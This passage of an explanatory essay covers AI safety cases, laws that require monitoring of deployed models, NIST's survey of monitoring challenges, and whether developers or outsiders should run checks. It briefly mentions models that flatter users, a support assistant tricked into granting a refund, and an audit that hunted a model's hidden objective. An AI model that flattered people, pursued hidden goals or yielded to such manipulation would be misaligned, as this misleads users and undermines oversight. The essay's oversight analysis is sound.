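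A long argument can also look stronger than it is. If a claim needs ten independent assumptions and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60% (0.95¹⁰). The case should therefore show which assumptions are necessary and which only add support.

People writing a safety case may also look mainly for evidence that the system is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" had undermined the work. OpenAI's dissenting report directly addresses this problem, but a colleague at the same company writes it.

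These objections are good reasons not to treat a safety case as proof, but weaker reasons to do without one. A developer with no written case still makes assumptions, and nobody can monitor unstated assumptions. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that OpenAI's plan would be enough, but thinks that fully implementing it would put the company far ahead of current practice.

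### What the law requires

Several laws already tell developers to monitor or re-evaluate their systems, but the EU has postponed its most detailed duties.

| Rules | What prompts a new check or report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Continuing duties to keep documentation current and, for the riskiest models, to evaluate and reduce risks | Applied since August 2, 2025 |
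| California's SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| US rules on medical devices | A significant change outside an authorised plan | In force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A substantial modification, plus monitoring throughout the system's life | From December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |

Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, such as those that score people's credit or select job applicants, will have to collect and analyse performance data for as long as a system is in use, and check that it still complies. Companies that deploy a system will also have to monitor it and tell the provider about risks. A *substantial modification* will require a new conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a system meets the Act's requirements. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan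 for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

If a lender's model stays the same but different people start to apply for loans, the model may stop working without any substantial modification, and only monitoring can reveal this. The 2026 amendments moved these duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. For most systems already on the market by then, the duties will apply only if the design later changes significantly.

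Providers of general-purpose models already have to keep their technical documentation up to date, including test results. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it, try to provoke failures, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also publish a framework, which they review every year, explaining how they decide whether a modification is substantial. The developer therefore largely decides when a modified model needs a new report, although outsiders can compare its stated test with what it does.

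The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of a medical device settle in advance how later changes will be checked, through a *predetermined change control plan*. The plan describes the changes the maker plans to make, the protocol for testing and releasing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application if it follows the protocol. For example, the maker of a classifier for eye disease could plan to retrain it for a new camera and release the update only if it still finds a stated share of cases in fresh images. The EU Act has a similar exception for systems that keep learning, if the provider planned and documented the changes at the first assessment.

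Under the FDA's approach, the maker fixes the test beforehand, which makes it hard to weaken after a disappointing result. The approach works best for foreseeable changes. It is much harder to apply when a language model gains an unexpected ability from further training.

### NIST's survey of monitoring

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has documented how unsettled the practice is. For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025, one for federal agencies, one for outside experts, and one for a large consortium. They report total attendance of over 250, though the figures for the three events add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted participants' statements and excerpts from the papers into six categories of monitoring. The examples in the last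 column are invented.

| Category | Question | Example for the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still work as intended? | Do customers' problems stay solved? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Do some servers give worse replies? |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people and of high quality? | Does it flatter customers? |
| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | Can someone trick it into a refund? |
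| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? | Does it respect consumer law? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Do some groups of customers consistently get worse help? |

An evaluation can fail to measure what was wanted in any of these categories. For instance, workshop participants raised sycophancy as a human factors question, so a team that monitored only functionality might have missed the GPT-4o problem. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, which may mean researchers have neglected them.

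The obstacles most relevant to the check are missing ground truth, the difficulty of detecting drift, the effort of long-term tracking, and the lack of agreed baselines and thresholds for action. A team needs a baseline to tell how far performance has moved and a threshold to decide when to act. Participants also mentioned the *streetlight effect*, the tendency to look where data are easy to get instead of where the problem is likely to be.

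Rao and colleagues record participants' questions about when to repeat an evaluation and who should do it, but do not answer them. Participants asked whether dates or events should prompt a new evaluation, and even "Does continuous really mean continuous?" They also asked who should monitor, who should fix what the monitoring finds, and how outside testing, which is often a single event, could become continuous. The material consists of notes and excerpts, with a literature cutoff of June 2025, so it shows what practitioners found difficult at that time but not how often monitoring fails.

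### Who should do the checking

Developers hold the weights, the training history and the logs, so they can run checks that nobody else can. They also lose money if a check delays a release. One workshop participant asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring when there are so many compliance failures. InfoCom reports that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's perplexity figures because they come from the company's internal code.

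The developer also may not know how customers use its model unless the companies that deploy it monitor this and report back. Those companies are often in the best position to observe the true outcome. In the support example, the developer of the underlying model has the conversations, but only the company that runs the service knows whether a customer came back within seven days.

Outside evaluators have less reason to hide a bad result, but they usually have less information. Rao and colleagues cite an account of the auditing game in which teams searched for a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. Logs may also contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent. Outsiders aren't always fully independent. For example, OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol.

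For common failures, an outsider needs surprisingly little data. About 300 randomly chosen replies with no serious failure would support a claim that fewer than 1% of replies fail, by the 3/n rule. The outsider could read them on the company's premises with names removed. But the outsider has to draw the sample from a complete list, because 300 clean replies that the company picked would show almost nothing. To judge whether the evaluation still matches the specification, the outsider also needs:

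- the exact claim, with its assumptions, indicators and limits, and the date when the developer fixed them
- the identity of the version tested and a log of later changes to weights, instructions, tools and filters
- the number of trials and failures, any cases the developer excluded, and the rules the graders followed
- true outcomes for a random sample of cases, including cases that no monitor flagged
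- incident reports, and the right to publish findings without the developer's approval

A sample of replies is far too small to detect rare, severe failures. To check for those, an outsider needs access to the safeguards, the training record and possibly the weights, which the developer has good security reasons to restrict. A few vetted evaluators working inside the company could have that access, though they might come to depend on the company they are checking. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027. This body could make results easier to compare, but its founders would be among the companies that have to meet its standards.

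Developers and deployers will have to do the routine checks, since only they can run them every day. Outside checks seem most valuable where the developer's judgement decides whether a check happens. Suppose a developer classes 200 changes in a year as immaterial, but 10 of them are harmful. An outsider who fully re-evaluates 20 of the 200, chosen at random, has about a 66% chance of testing at least one of the harmful ones. The developer can't predict which changes the outsider will choose, so it also has a reason to classify all of them carefully.
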